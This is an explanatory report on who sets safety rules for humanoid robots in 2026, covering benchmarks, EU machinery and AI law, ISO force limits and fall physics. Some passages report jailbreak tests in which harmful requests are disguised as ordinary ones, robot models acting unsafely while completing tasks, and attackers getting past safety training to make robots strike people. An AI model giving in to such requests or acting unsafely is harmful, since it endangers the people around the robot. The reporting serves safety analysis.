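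DeepMind has added two parts in 2026. ASIMOV-Agentic, from July, tests whether the reasoning model blocks unsafe actions by the robot model below it, recognizes impossible tasks, and asks a person when unsure. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

The newest part, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, it contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them, against 82% for ER 2. Gemini Robotics 2.5, the robotics model released that day, did not achieve the 99.5% score. A robot maker that wants that level of resistance has to put a frontier model on top of the robotics model.

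### Where the models stand in late 2026

DeepMind has opened its robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, to its robotics partners. 凤凰网 reports that in more than 200 kinds of real task, such as tying a bow on a gift box, the model succeeded 30% to 100% more often than DeepMind's earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and worked 20% to 30% faster.

DeepMind also tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. ER tracked the job while 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts. If it was 50, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. If it was 1,000, the rate is almost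 certainly between 94% and 98%. The figure measures whether the brackets reached the right containers, not how the robot behaved around the people on the line.

General language models are catching up with this specialized kind. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Frontier Red Team* that how much a general model can do depends on how it connects to the machine. Models that had to drive the joints themselves mostly failed, but models that supervised a ready-made controller could complete real navigation and handling tasks, so they still need someone else's software to keep the robot upright.

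Robots have improved faster than forecast. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of household challenges that robots beat within months. He had assumed that spreading peanut butter and inserting a key would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence, an American robot-model company, did both using only camera images. This has mixed implications for safety rules, since a robot that works by sight can do more jobs without being able to feel how hard it is pressing.

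### What Nvidia supplies

Chinese robot makers rely on Nvidia for both onboard chips and training software, according to MERICS. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's Jetson Thor module, its newest onboard computer for robots. Unitree trains its robots in complex movements using Isaac Lab, Nvidia's software for learning by trial and error in simulation. Galbot used another Nvidia simulator to produce a dataset of hand grasps.

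This gives the United States a hold over supply, though its export controls haven't so far focused on chips of this type. It gives Nvidia much less control over how the robots behave. When Unitree trains a robot in simulation, Unitree's engineers choose which actions earn or lose points, and Nvidia's software runs the training whatever they choose. If brushing against a bystander loses no points, the robot won't learn to avoid it. Nvidia's own robot model, GR00T, is the exception, because a trained model comes with learned behavior.

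The chip affects safety indirectly, by limiting the size of the model that a robot can carry. Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models of the sort that fit on a device generally scored lower on recognizing danger. MERICS notes that the processors in Jetson modules calculate quickly but have relatively low memory bandwidth, which slows down large language models in particular. So a robot maker has to choose between a small model on board that is less likely to recognize dangers such as hot coffee and a large one elsewhere that takes longer to answer and needs a connection. Sermanet and colleagues see a shared constitution as a partial remedy, because a small model can be given rules that it did not learn in training.

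### Chinese and American models compared

MERICS judges that the United States leads in robot models. Google DeepMind originated the vision-language-action model with RT-2 and remains a leader. Chinese teams are making progress in particular areas but lack general models of their own. AgiBot's GO-1, from 2025, includes a model that handles images and language, but MERICS doesn't count it as a full vision-language-action model. Galbot has three separate models, for grasping, navigation and shop work. The United States gets an A for computation and data processing, ahead of Chinese companies, in the same Chinese ranking that puts it last for key components.

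Test scores don't settle the matter. The first ASIMOV paper scored only Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second compared the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Neither includes a Chinese or open-weight model, so the benchmark can't show whether a robot running Alibaba's Qwen would act safely. Scores for ability are also hard to compare. DeepMind measures Gemini Robotics 2.5 against its own earlier work, and success rates come from different tasks, such as sorting brackets in Hungary or stocking shelves in Beijing.

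A fair comparison would test all the models in the same scenes. *Look Before You Jump In*, a benchmark published in November 2026, does this for twelve general models from eight developers, both closed and open-weight, and five robot models, using simulated household hazards. It presents each hazardous scene with the original instruction and three rewordings, and includes safe scenes so that a model can't look careful by refusing everything.

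A general model can choose "refuse" from its list of actions, but a robot model only produces arm movements. The closest it can get to refusing is to do nothing, which the benchmark counts as a refusal. If a maker runs a robot model with no general model above it, the robot can't explain why it has stopped. Its customers would then have trouble telling a refusal from a fault.

### Downloaded models and homemade ones

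The case for the model developers is weakest for open-weight models. A licence may forbid dangerous uses, but the developer can't take the model back from someone who ignores the terms. The rules trained into the model aren't secure either. If 200 examples can teach a model to respect a weight limit, a similar number can probably teach it to ignore one.

Defenders can answer that few buyers will bother to remove a model's safety rules. A start-up that downloads a model to fold laundry has no reason to spend a week removing its restrictions on using chainsaws, so the developer's defaults would survive in most robots without anyone enforcing them. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but it conflicts with the usual assumption about who benefits, because a downloadable model from Hangzhou spreads its defaults just as well as one from California. An American laboratory that offers its best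 model only through a paid interface has more control over each customer but, quite possibly, fewer customers.

Robot makers can also train their own models. Figure AI runs its humanoids on its own model, Helix, and AgiBot builds facilities where robots generate training data. When one company makes both the body and the model, its lead in one can't be separated from its lead in the other, and the rules come from wherever the company is based. DeepMind's reach is also limited. Parada thanks three robot companies as partners, Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, but not AgiBot or Unitree, the two largest humanoid makers. A buyer can still put a general model on top of a Unitree G1, as *HODAgent* did, but then the buyer chooses the rules by choosing the model.

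### Behavior without guarantees

The last objection is that a trained rule makes a behavior more likely but does not guarantee it. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes that a model's refusals are a weak physical safety boundary.

Robots can also behave unsafely when nobody is trying to misuse them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the physical world, cites SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark that checks every moment of a simulated task against safety rules. Robot models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts. In simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one rule. In the paper's example, a program puts the coffee pot on the burner but hits something else on the way. The paper also describes an evaluation in which a frontier model directly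 moved a real robot's gripper. The testers stopped it after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

Safety engineers measure reliability on a different scale. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail, and even its lowest grade allows a function in continuous use less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If someone gave a robot one disguised harmful request every working day, and every lapse were dangerous, a robot with Gemini 4 Argon's 99.5% would give in about once in 200 days, or 1,600 hours of eight-hour shifts. That is about sixty times the rate the lowest grade allows. Jindal and colleagues say that embodied AI should eventually meet this standard. Until it does, a factory that needs a certified figure will have to get it from the safety controller, and the model's rules will apply in addition.

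## The case that the importing markets set the rules

A factory gets a certified failure rate from a robot maker only if it can refuse to buy without one. The third view holds that importing markets have the same power, because whoever controls entry to a large, rich market can tell a robot maker in Hangzhou and a model developer in California what a robot must do before it can be sold there.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, developed the theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) to explain why companies follow European Union rules in places where the EU has no authority. Companies must obey EU rules to sell in the EU, and she argues that making everything to the strictest rule often costs less than keeping two versions. Governments elsewhere may then copy the rule, sometimes because exporters who already comply ask them to.

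Bradford gives five conditions for one market's rules to spread to others. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to write and enforce rules and must want strict ones. The rules must cover sales to buyers who can't move elsewhere, as consumers usually can't. And making different versions of the product for different markets must be costly.

The last condition explains two decisions by Apple. It changed the iPhone's charging port to USB-C worldwide in 2023, shortly before EU law would have required it, and so avoided building two kinds of phone. When another EU law forced it to allow rival app stores, it did so in the EU first, because software can behave differently in each country.

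European officials take this view of technology in general. In October 2026 Stéphane Séjourné, a vice-president of the European Commission, said Europe "must continue to set the rules", according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Robots are a harder test of this view than phones are.

### A small market with high wages

By units sold, the EU hardly meets the first condition. If Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, the EU bought less than 22%, because the rest also went to the United States, Japan and other markets. A maker could ignore the EU for now and lose few sales.

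European customers could pay more for robots than Chinese customers. The estimated break-even price in China is 160,000 yuan, just under €20,000. A German factory worker costs an employer at least five times as much as a Chinese one, so a robot that did the same work would break even at around €100,000 in Germany. Makers in a price war at home therefore have good reason to sell in Europe.

Compliance costs reduce that gain. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports an estimate by European machinery associations that the EU's new cybersecurity rules for machines cost more than €1 million per platform, and €5 million for some makers. The associations were asking for a delay, so the figures may be too high. At €1 million per platform, a company that sells 1,000 robots in Europe pays €1,000 per robot, which AgiBot or Unitree could absorb. A company that sells 50 pays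 €20,000 per robot, more than the price of a Unitree G1. Strict rules in Europe could therefore strengthen the two largest Chinese makers against their smaller rivals.

Europe's influence over robot rules also depends on who buys the robots. A hospital in Lyon can't move abroad to avoid a robot rule, but a manufacturer that finds compliant robots too slow can do the work in another country and ship the goods to Europe. The EU therefore has the most influence over robots that work among patients, shoppers and children.

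### What is costly to vary

Hardware meets Bradford's last condition fairly well. Adding a separate safety controller or a reserve battery changes a humanoid's wiring, weight and balance, and the maker may have to retrain its walking software. A company that builds 10,000 robots a year would rather make those changes once, for all its markets.

The maker can set a different speed limit or list of forbidden requests for each country in an update. So the theory predicts that European rules about hardware will spread, while rules about software settings will mostly stay in Europe.

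Paperwork already varies by market. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* describes a Chinese framework that grades a robot's intelligence from 1 to 5, and an American one that assesses a specific task in a specific workplace. A Chinese grade has no standing in the United States or Europe, so the exporter has to document the robot again. That costs money, but the exporter can prepare separate documents for each of the three markets and still describe the same robot.

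Some makers may go further and build different machines. Zhang (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the University of Technology Sydney, expects many companies to design products for two sets of rules despite the cost. If even the hardware differs, the Brussels effect fails for humanoids. Comparing a robot sold in Europe with the equivalent model sold elsewhere would settle this, but that has to wait until the main European law applies.

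### What EU law will require of a robot

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers imported machines, including second-hand ones. A maker can sell a robot in the EU only if a company established there takes on certain legal duties for it.

Several requirements are hard for a balancing robot to meet. Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard or cause any moving part or held object to fall. The machine must also be stable enough not to overturn. Read literally, these requirements rule out a humanoid that collapses when someone cuts the power. A maker could still choose whether its robot kneels or sits down on reserve power, but would struggle to defend one that collapses beside a worker.

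The maker's risk assessment must cover planned software updates and the ways the robot's behavior will change as it becomes more autonomous. Designers must also consider the psychological stress of working with the machine. Anyone who alters a robot in a way its maker didn't plan must assess it again if the change creates a danger that calls for significant new protection. A warehouse that replaces a G1's walking software, and loses the speed limit as a result, could have to do this. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* adds that machines must identify the software they need to run safely and collect evidence of every intervention in it, even authorized ones.

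Makers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories that need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Two concern systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. According to IBF Solutions, manufacturers complained that nobody had settled what that phrase means. It is unclear, for example, whether it covers a model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory.

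### When AI counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act was going to add its own duties for high-risk AI in machines, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machines out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. The law firm Freshfields notes that medical devices and toys stay under the Act, so a care robot sold as a medical device could face different rules from the same robot in a warehouse.

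The new requirements will apply to only some robots. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Irish paper that reproduces a British government memorandum, sets out two conditions. The AI must be a safety component, meaning that it exists to prevent harm or could endanger people if it failed. The machine must also belong to a category subject to outside assessment, even if its maker can avoid that assessment by following a harmonized standard. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

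*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects safety. A robot that relies on such a system to stop its arm probably falls under the strict rules. If a conventional safety controller protects people and a learned model only plans the work, the maker can argue that the model provides automation, which the Omnibus excludes from safety functions.

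This gives makers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety controller, which is probably good engineering. The effect on the models is worse, because under the Omnibus, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider declares. A developer who advertises that its model keeps hot coffee away from toddlers is declaring a safety purpose, while one who calls the same behavior user assistance may not be. The law could therefore discourage developers from vouching for the rules they are best placed to write.

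### Cybersecurity and liability

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Makers have had to report attacks on their products since September 2026, and the remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. According to The Agility Effect, a company magazine, component makers inform the firm that assembles the system, and that firm informs customers and authorities for five years. Chinese exporters can follow these dates through Chinese sources. *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*, a notice from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, gives the day on which the Act replaces the older rules for radio equipment.

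The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone hurt by a Chinese robot can claim against the importer and against the maker of a defective component, who may be an American model developer. Developers who supply free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, so a robot maker who builds it in carries the risk. If a robot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

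A breach of the Machinery Regulation can therefore cost a company money even if no inspector notices it. This is the importing market's furthest-reaching influence on both the robot's body and its model, but it applies only after someone has been hurt.

### Late standards and thin enforcement

The machinery date has not changed. Industry associations asked the Commission to delay the cybersecurity provisions until December 2027, and at first wanted at least two extra years for the AI provisions. European trade unions objected that companies that had ignored a known requirement wouldn't use the extra time. In April 2026 the Commission told its advisers that it foresaw no delay, according to the minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) confirmed in September that changes to the AI Act had not moved the machinery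 date.

The AI duties have been delayed. A Council of the EU timeline gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, sixteen months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, a year later than planned. The Omnibus attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of standards.

Robots have the same problem. Le Fil Robotique summarizes a guide that checked five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots and found that ISO had published none of them. So in January makers will have to comply with a strict law without an agreed way to show that they do. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to limit their liability by assessing risks against current technical standards and considering the state of science. The maker of a humanoid with no learned safety function will mostly assess its own compliance.

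When the standards arrive, other countries will have helped write them. According to the Commission's minutes, there were about 800 harmonized standards under the old machinery law, 49% of them international texts. Robot Today reports that experts from two American robot makers, Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics, and from the American trade association A3 lead the group drafting the standard for balancing robots.

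Europe can still refuse a standard. At the April meeting, France pointed out that a revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk, would allow alternatives to physical guards where guards are impractical, although the Machinery Regulation appears to require them. The group broadly agreed that the draft needed to change. Drafters have a reason to listen, because a standard that the Commission won't list loses most of its value for companies selling in Europe.

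Policing a market is harder than refusing a text, and the Commission also told the group that national inspectors lack resources and that current rules fail to keep non-compliant products out. Its October proposal would cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four, EUbusiness reports, and would let the Commission fall back on its own specifications in some cases. Parliament and the member states still have to consider it. Even four years is a long time in an industry where AgiBot doubled its total output in about six months.

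Critics add that Europe makes few humanoids. Bradford's theory doesn't require it to. American internet companies changed their privacy practices to suit European law even though Europe had no rival of similar size. But the theory does require strict rules, and *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, an academic article, calls the Machinery Regulation a limited and conservative response to the European Parliament's 2017 request for a law on smart robots.

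### Insurers, certifiers and carmakers

Private companies can also control entry to a market. In the 1890s American fire insurers, who were paying for fires caused by bad wiring, funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Its mark became a condition of sale for much electrical equipment, though no law required it.

Germany's statutory accident insurers, which pay for workplace injuries, funded a University of Mainz study that measured how much pressure it took to cause pain in 100 volunteers. ISO used the results in its guidance on how hard a robot arm may touch a person. An arm maker in Shenzhen that follows this guidance is therefore following limits based on research that German insurers funded. An insurer that wanted a similar limit for falling humanoids would probably have to fund new research, because the danger is different.

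The new liability rules expose importers to claims, so importers will want cover from commercial insurers. Insurers can't price the risk well with so few accidents on record, and may simply require a fence around the robot.

Certifiers influence the rules by interpreting them. Europe's notified bodies agree on common readings of the machinery law, and the Commission's expert group endorsed sixteen of these readings at its April meeting. A maker who needs a certificate has to satisfy the certifiers who use them.

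Large buyers have the most detailed control. Le Fil Robotique advises companies to decide, before they talk to a maker, where a humanoid will work, what it will do and whom it will meet, because the use determines which standards apply. When Mercedes-Benz tried an American humanoid with an American model in Hungary and Germany, it had the final say over where the robot stood and who could approach it. A carmaker with plants on several continents will probably want one specification for all of them, which would extend one country's rule to its plants elsewhere.

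Buyers also turn voluntary standards into requirements. The Robot Report's *Are suppliers ready for new robot safety standards?* (2026) describes the 2025 edition of ISO's industrial robot standard as becoming mandatory for products with the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. The standard is legally optional, but a supplier whose customers all ask for it has to meet it in practice.

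### Two blocs and the countries between them

Zhang's account gives Europe a smaller role. She argues that safety, certification and data rules for robots increasingly involve national security screening, and that the industry is therefore drifting toward an American bloc and a Chinese one. A third country that buys robots from one bloc also gets its technical norms. Her example is Southeast Asia, where Chinese robots are gaining ground in factories. A country there with no humanoid rules of its own would in practice accept the maker's rules.

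Britain is evidence that importing markets do set the rules. It left the EU and could write its own machinery rules, but according to the memorandum, Britain will keep recognizing the CE mark and plans to update its law in line with the Machinery Regulation, after overwhelming support from the businesses and others it consulted. Serbia is preparing to adopt the European version of the humanoid standard. Both countries trade heavily with the EU, so they show that European rules spread to neighbors but are weak evidence about Indonesia.

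Zhang doubts that the split will be complete, because supply chains cross it and the work at ISO gives both sides a common baseline. Europe could still widen the split by favoring its own robots. Zhang cites a press report that a leaked draft of an EU industrial law listed robotics among its "made in Europe" sectors. Such a preference would weaken the Brussels effect, because a Chinese maker with little hope of selling in Europe has little reason to follow its rules.

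### What Japan, South Korea and Germany can still influence

Japan's hold over components is loosening in places. Zhang reports that Chinese companies such as Green Harmonic sell one kind of precision gearbox for 30% to 50% less than Japanese suppliers, and that domestic producers have over 30% of the Chinese market. China still depends on Japanese and European machine tools to make such parts precisely. Japan could delay a Chinese robot by withholding a machine tool, but that wouldn't determine how the robot behaves near a child. Certification gives Japan more say over behavior. In 2014 a Japanese body issued the first certificate under ISO's standard for personal care robots, for a Panasonic care bed that turns into a wheelchair.

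South Korea is best placed through Hyundai, the carmaker that controls Boston Dynamics. Boston Dynamics makes humanoid robots and has engineers in the ISO group, and Hyundai runs factories that could buy the robots. Hyundai can test a stopping rule on its own production lines and bring the results to the committee.

Germany influences the rules through EU law. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a thin source, says that the machinery exemption in the Omnibus followed lobbying by Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Freshfields ranks the exemption among the most contentious points in the negotiations. Bitkom's *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act*, a statement from the German digital industry association, welcomed the deal for sparing companies double testing and asked for the same treatment for medical devices and radio equipment. German manufacturers wanted relief for the machines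 they build and export, but the exemption also applies to humanoids from Unitree, whose Hangzhou headquarters Merz had visited a few months earlier.

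## Which dangers are controlled in the body and which in the model

Someone has to build the safety rules that a market demands into the robot. A rule against crushing hands becomes a numerical limit in a joint or a safety controller, both of which the robot maker supplies. A rule against giving a child bleach becomes part of a model's training or instructions. The makers have the better claim to set the rules if the body prevents most of the harm that robots could do, and the developers do if the model prevents most of it.

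The main hazards are collision and crushing, falls, battery fire, loss of connection, misread instructions and unsafe use of objects. Engineers understand collision best, because robot arms have worked beside people for years.

### How fast an arm may touch a chest

ISO/TS 15066, the ISO guidance on contact between robots and people, sets a maximum force for each region of the body. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the values. A robot may press on a person's chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase, but on the face with only 65. The limits mark the point where pressure starts to hurt, which researchers in Mainz measured at 29 places on volunteers' bodies.

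An engineer also needs to know how fast the arm may move. The guidance gets from force to speed by treating the body part as a mass behind a spring, and Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, lay out the steps. Suppose an arm with effective mass m_R hits a body part with effective mass m_H at speed v. The tissue compresses until the two move at the same speed, and at that moment the force peaks. Conservation of momentum fixes the shared speed. The kinetic energy that has gone into the tissue by then is ½μv², where μ is the combined effective mass, m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H). A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

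v = F / √(μk)

The guidance gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The arm's effective mass is the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) puts the moving parts of an arm from the German company KUKA at about 20 kilograms, so with an empty hand its effective mass is 10. Then μ is 8 kilograms, and the arm may touch the chest at up to 140 / √(8 × 25,000), or 0.31 metres per second. An arm with 200 kilograms of moving parts has an effective mass of 100 and a μ of 28.6, which lowers the limit to 0.17.

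| Contact with the chest | Light arm | Heavy arm |
|---|---|---|
| Person free to move back, 140 N | 0.31 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Same, but contact under half a second, 280 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Person pinned against a wall, 140 N | 0.28 m/s | 0.09 m/s |

The second row is higher because the guidance allows twice the force in a very short contact. In the third row the chest can't recoil, so the formula treats it as infinitely heavy and μ equals the mass of the arm. The guidance has no separate calculation for this case, and Zanella and colleagues recommend adding one. The calculation matters most for heavy robots, because a tenfold increase in mass reduces the arm's allowed speed by about half when the person can step back and by about two thirds when they can't.

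The same formula can be applied to a 70-kilogram humanoid that walks into someone. If the whole robot counts as moving parts, its effective mass is 35 kilograms and the speed limit for a brief hit is about 0.41 metres per second, less than a third of normal walking pace. The figure is rough because ISO wrote the guidance for arms, but it suggests that a humanoid near people must walk very slowly, stop before it touches anyone, or wear padding. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) calculates that allowing for a soft cover can double the permitted speed of a KUKA arm, from 0.16 to 0.32 metres per second.

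Current caps, speed limits, padding and low weight are all built into the robot's body. A current cap in the joint limits how hard the robot can keep pressing, but it does little about the first blow, because the arm already has momentum. A speed limit in the safety controller reduces the force of that blow. Padding and low weight need no software, so they still work if the controller fails. The model can plan a path around people, and a mistake in the plan does little harm as long as the body's limits hold.

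The contact limits no longer protect people when the robot picks up a knife. Zanella and colleagues explain that the force values assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and that the permitted force shrinks with the area. For a blade it is close to zero. The electronics in the joint have no information about what is in the hand, so something else has to recognize the knife. ISO's 2025 revision of its industrial robot standard, which adopted the contact limits unchanged, accordingly dropped the idea of a collaborative robot. Only an application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job with a particular tool, can now count as collaborative. A maker in Hangzhou can guarantee that the empty hand is safe, but the buyer has to assess the tool and the job.

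### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

In an ordinary machine, the emergency stop opens two heavy-duty switches that cut the current to the motors. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite a reference design in which this part of the stop has a calculated rate of about one dangerous failure per 690 million hours. They work for Siemens, which sells such equipment, but the calculation follows an established method.

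A humanoid falls over when its power is cut. Its weight sits high above two small feet, and it stays up only because a controller keeps correcting the torque in its ankles, knees and hips. Without power, the joints go slack and the knees fold. Ding and colleagues call this lack of a safe state without power the fail-passive gap.

The energy of the fall is the robot's weight times the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 70-kilogram humanoid as tall as an adult, with a drop of about 0.8 metres, that is 70 × 9.8 × 0.8, or roughly 550 joules. For a robot the size of Unitree's G1, at 35 kilograms and with a drop of 0.6 metres, it is about 200 joules. The contact guidance limits a brief hit to the chest to about 1.6 joules. Most of a falling robot's energy would go into the floor, but 1% of the larger robot's 550 joules would be more than three times the chest limit. If the larger robot topples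 like a rigid pole, its head lands at about 7 metres per second.

A humanoid has to stop with its motors running, and that takes time. Ding and colleagues built a work cell around a G1, with a light curtain that triggers a stop when someone breaks the beam. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, and the worst case from broken beam to standstill was about 1.1 seconds. ISO's rule for placing such curtains assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. In 1.1 seconds that person would cover nearly 1.8 metres, in a cell that measured 3 metres by 1.5. Stopping time also depends on when in the stride the command arrives, because a robot with one foot in the air generally has to put it down first.

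At some moments a humanoid robot can't stop safely at all. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that the stopping software can bring the robot from its current posture and speed to a stable stand without a fall or a forbidden collision. They simulated stops from many postures, trained a neural network on the outcomes, and put the network on a real G1. The network can trigger a stop before the robot gets into a posture from which stopping fails.

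*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) deals with robots that are already past that point, for example in the middle of a fast run, where forcing an upright stop can do more harm than a controlled fall. Its system chooses between the two, and in simulation it stopped a G1 successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions. Those positions came from recorded human movements outside the training data, so the remaining 3.6% probably overstates the everyday risk. But a certifier needs the rate of dangerous failures per hour of use, which can't be calculated from this percentage. Ding and colleagues had the same problem with the G1's own balancing software, which has no known failure rate and runs on a computer that isn't built for safety functions. They could assess only the curtain, the button and the external safety computer by established methods.

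The software that controls falls is usually a trained model. But that model comes from the robot maker, or from whoever replaced the maker's model, so better training of a frontier model at Google or OpenAI wouldn't change how the robot falls.

### What the ISO draft proposes

ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for industrial robots that must balance to stay upright, addresses the gap that Ding and colleagues describe. According to Novanta, the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let each manufacturer choose how to achieve them. For example, a rule might require that an emergency stop not endanger a bystander, but let the manufacturer decide whether the robot stands still, kneels or sits down. The three-year schedule would put publication around the middle of 2028. A second part, on installing such robots in a particular workplace, will follow.

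A rule about outcomes needs an agreed way of measuring them. Prather, who led the IEEE study group on humanoids, ranks instability as the top safety concern. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he proposes that bodies such as ASTM, IEEE and the American measurement institute NIST define how to measure stability, while ISO and its American counterpart ANSI define how a robot must behave when it loses its balance. Until there is an agreed measure of stability, every maker has to use its own to argue that its robot falls rarely enough.

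For now, companies usually protect people by keeping them away from the robots. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company added safety equipment to its warehouse humanoid, Digit, in stages. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger, because the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Later versions carry the controller on board and come to a controlled stop before the power goes off. Every Digit at a customer's site still works behind physical barriers.

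### Fire and lost connections

Battery fire is the hazard a model can do least to control. A lithium-ion cell that overheats can set off its neighbours, so electronics monitor each cell's voltage and temperature and disconnect the pack when a reading is abnormal. If the electronics fail, only the construction of the pack, such as its spacers, vents and casing, limits the fire. Here too the makers follow rules set by others, since carriers require lithium batteries to pass United Nations transport tests before shipment. Disconnecting a humanoid's battery protects the cells but makes the robot fall, so the maker has to decide how many seconds of warning the balance controller gets.

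Protection against a lost connection has to be on the robot itself. In their work cell, Ding and colleagues broke the link between the G1 and its external safety computer in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, and tested each three times. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 20%.

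A robot that loses its connection also loses any model that runs in the cloud, along with the rules trained into it. If the robot relied on that model to detect toddlers, it stops detecting them. The model's developer can't write the rule for this case unless it also supplies a smaller model that runs on the robot.

### When every force limit holds

Suppose a kitchen worker asks a robot for water, and it hands over a clear descaling acid in a similar jug. The arm moves slowly and grips gently, so none of the body's safety limits is triggered. To prevent the harm, the model has to read the label, recognize that the liquid would injure the worker's throat, and ask if it is unsure.

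The standards for robot bodies mostly do not cover such cases. ISO's draft for balancing robots explicitly excludes hazards from handling dangerous loads such as acids and molten metals. The standard for service robots comes closer. Jae-Seong Lee says in Robotics Center's interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that guidance related to this standard identifies incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard but offers no binding criteria or test methods for them. A maker can therefore list choosing the wrong jug as a hazard in its risk assessment without having to show how often the robot does it.

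Even the best models in Jindal and colleagues' 2025 tests missed some likely injuries, and the robot models in SafeVLA-Bench's simulations often acted unsafely while completing their tasks. Neither set of tests measures how often a real kitchen robot would pick the wrong jug, but no force or speed limit would prevent that kind of error.

Perlo and colleagues describe how these errors arise in robot models that combine vision and language. The model misidentifies an object and then builds a plausible plan around the mistake, so the robot's movements look normal. They also describe an error that doesn't depend on misidentification, in which a robot sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

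The body and the model each control part of the danger from misread instructions. If a robot takes "move over there" to mean the spot where a child is sitting, its speed and force limits still hold, and a person can press the stop button, which doesn't depend on the model. A shouted "stop" does depend on the model if the robot handles it as speech. The body's limits help against a model's errors when the robot's own movement causes the harm, whatever the reason for the movement, but not when the harm comes through an object or a substance. The same is true of deliberate misuse. Perlo and colleagues warn that attackers who get past a model's safety training could make robots run into people or detonate explosives, and a speed limit helps only against the collisions.

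Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for protection that doesn't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that the arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. These measures make sense for a swinging arm but do nothing about the descaler. If the model makes a mistake there, the only remaining safeguards are in the workplace, such as a locked cupboard, a barcode the robot must scan, or a colleague who smells the jug.

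A zone around a person also requires the robot to detect where the person is, so the safety system again includes a model. Agility plans to run its human-detection function on an Nvidia safety computer inside the next Digit, so that the robot can work near people without barriers. This narrow model does one job, which a certifier can test. A robot maker and a chip company supply it, so a lead in general AI models gives a laboratory little say over it.

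### What has gone wrong so far

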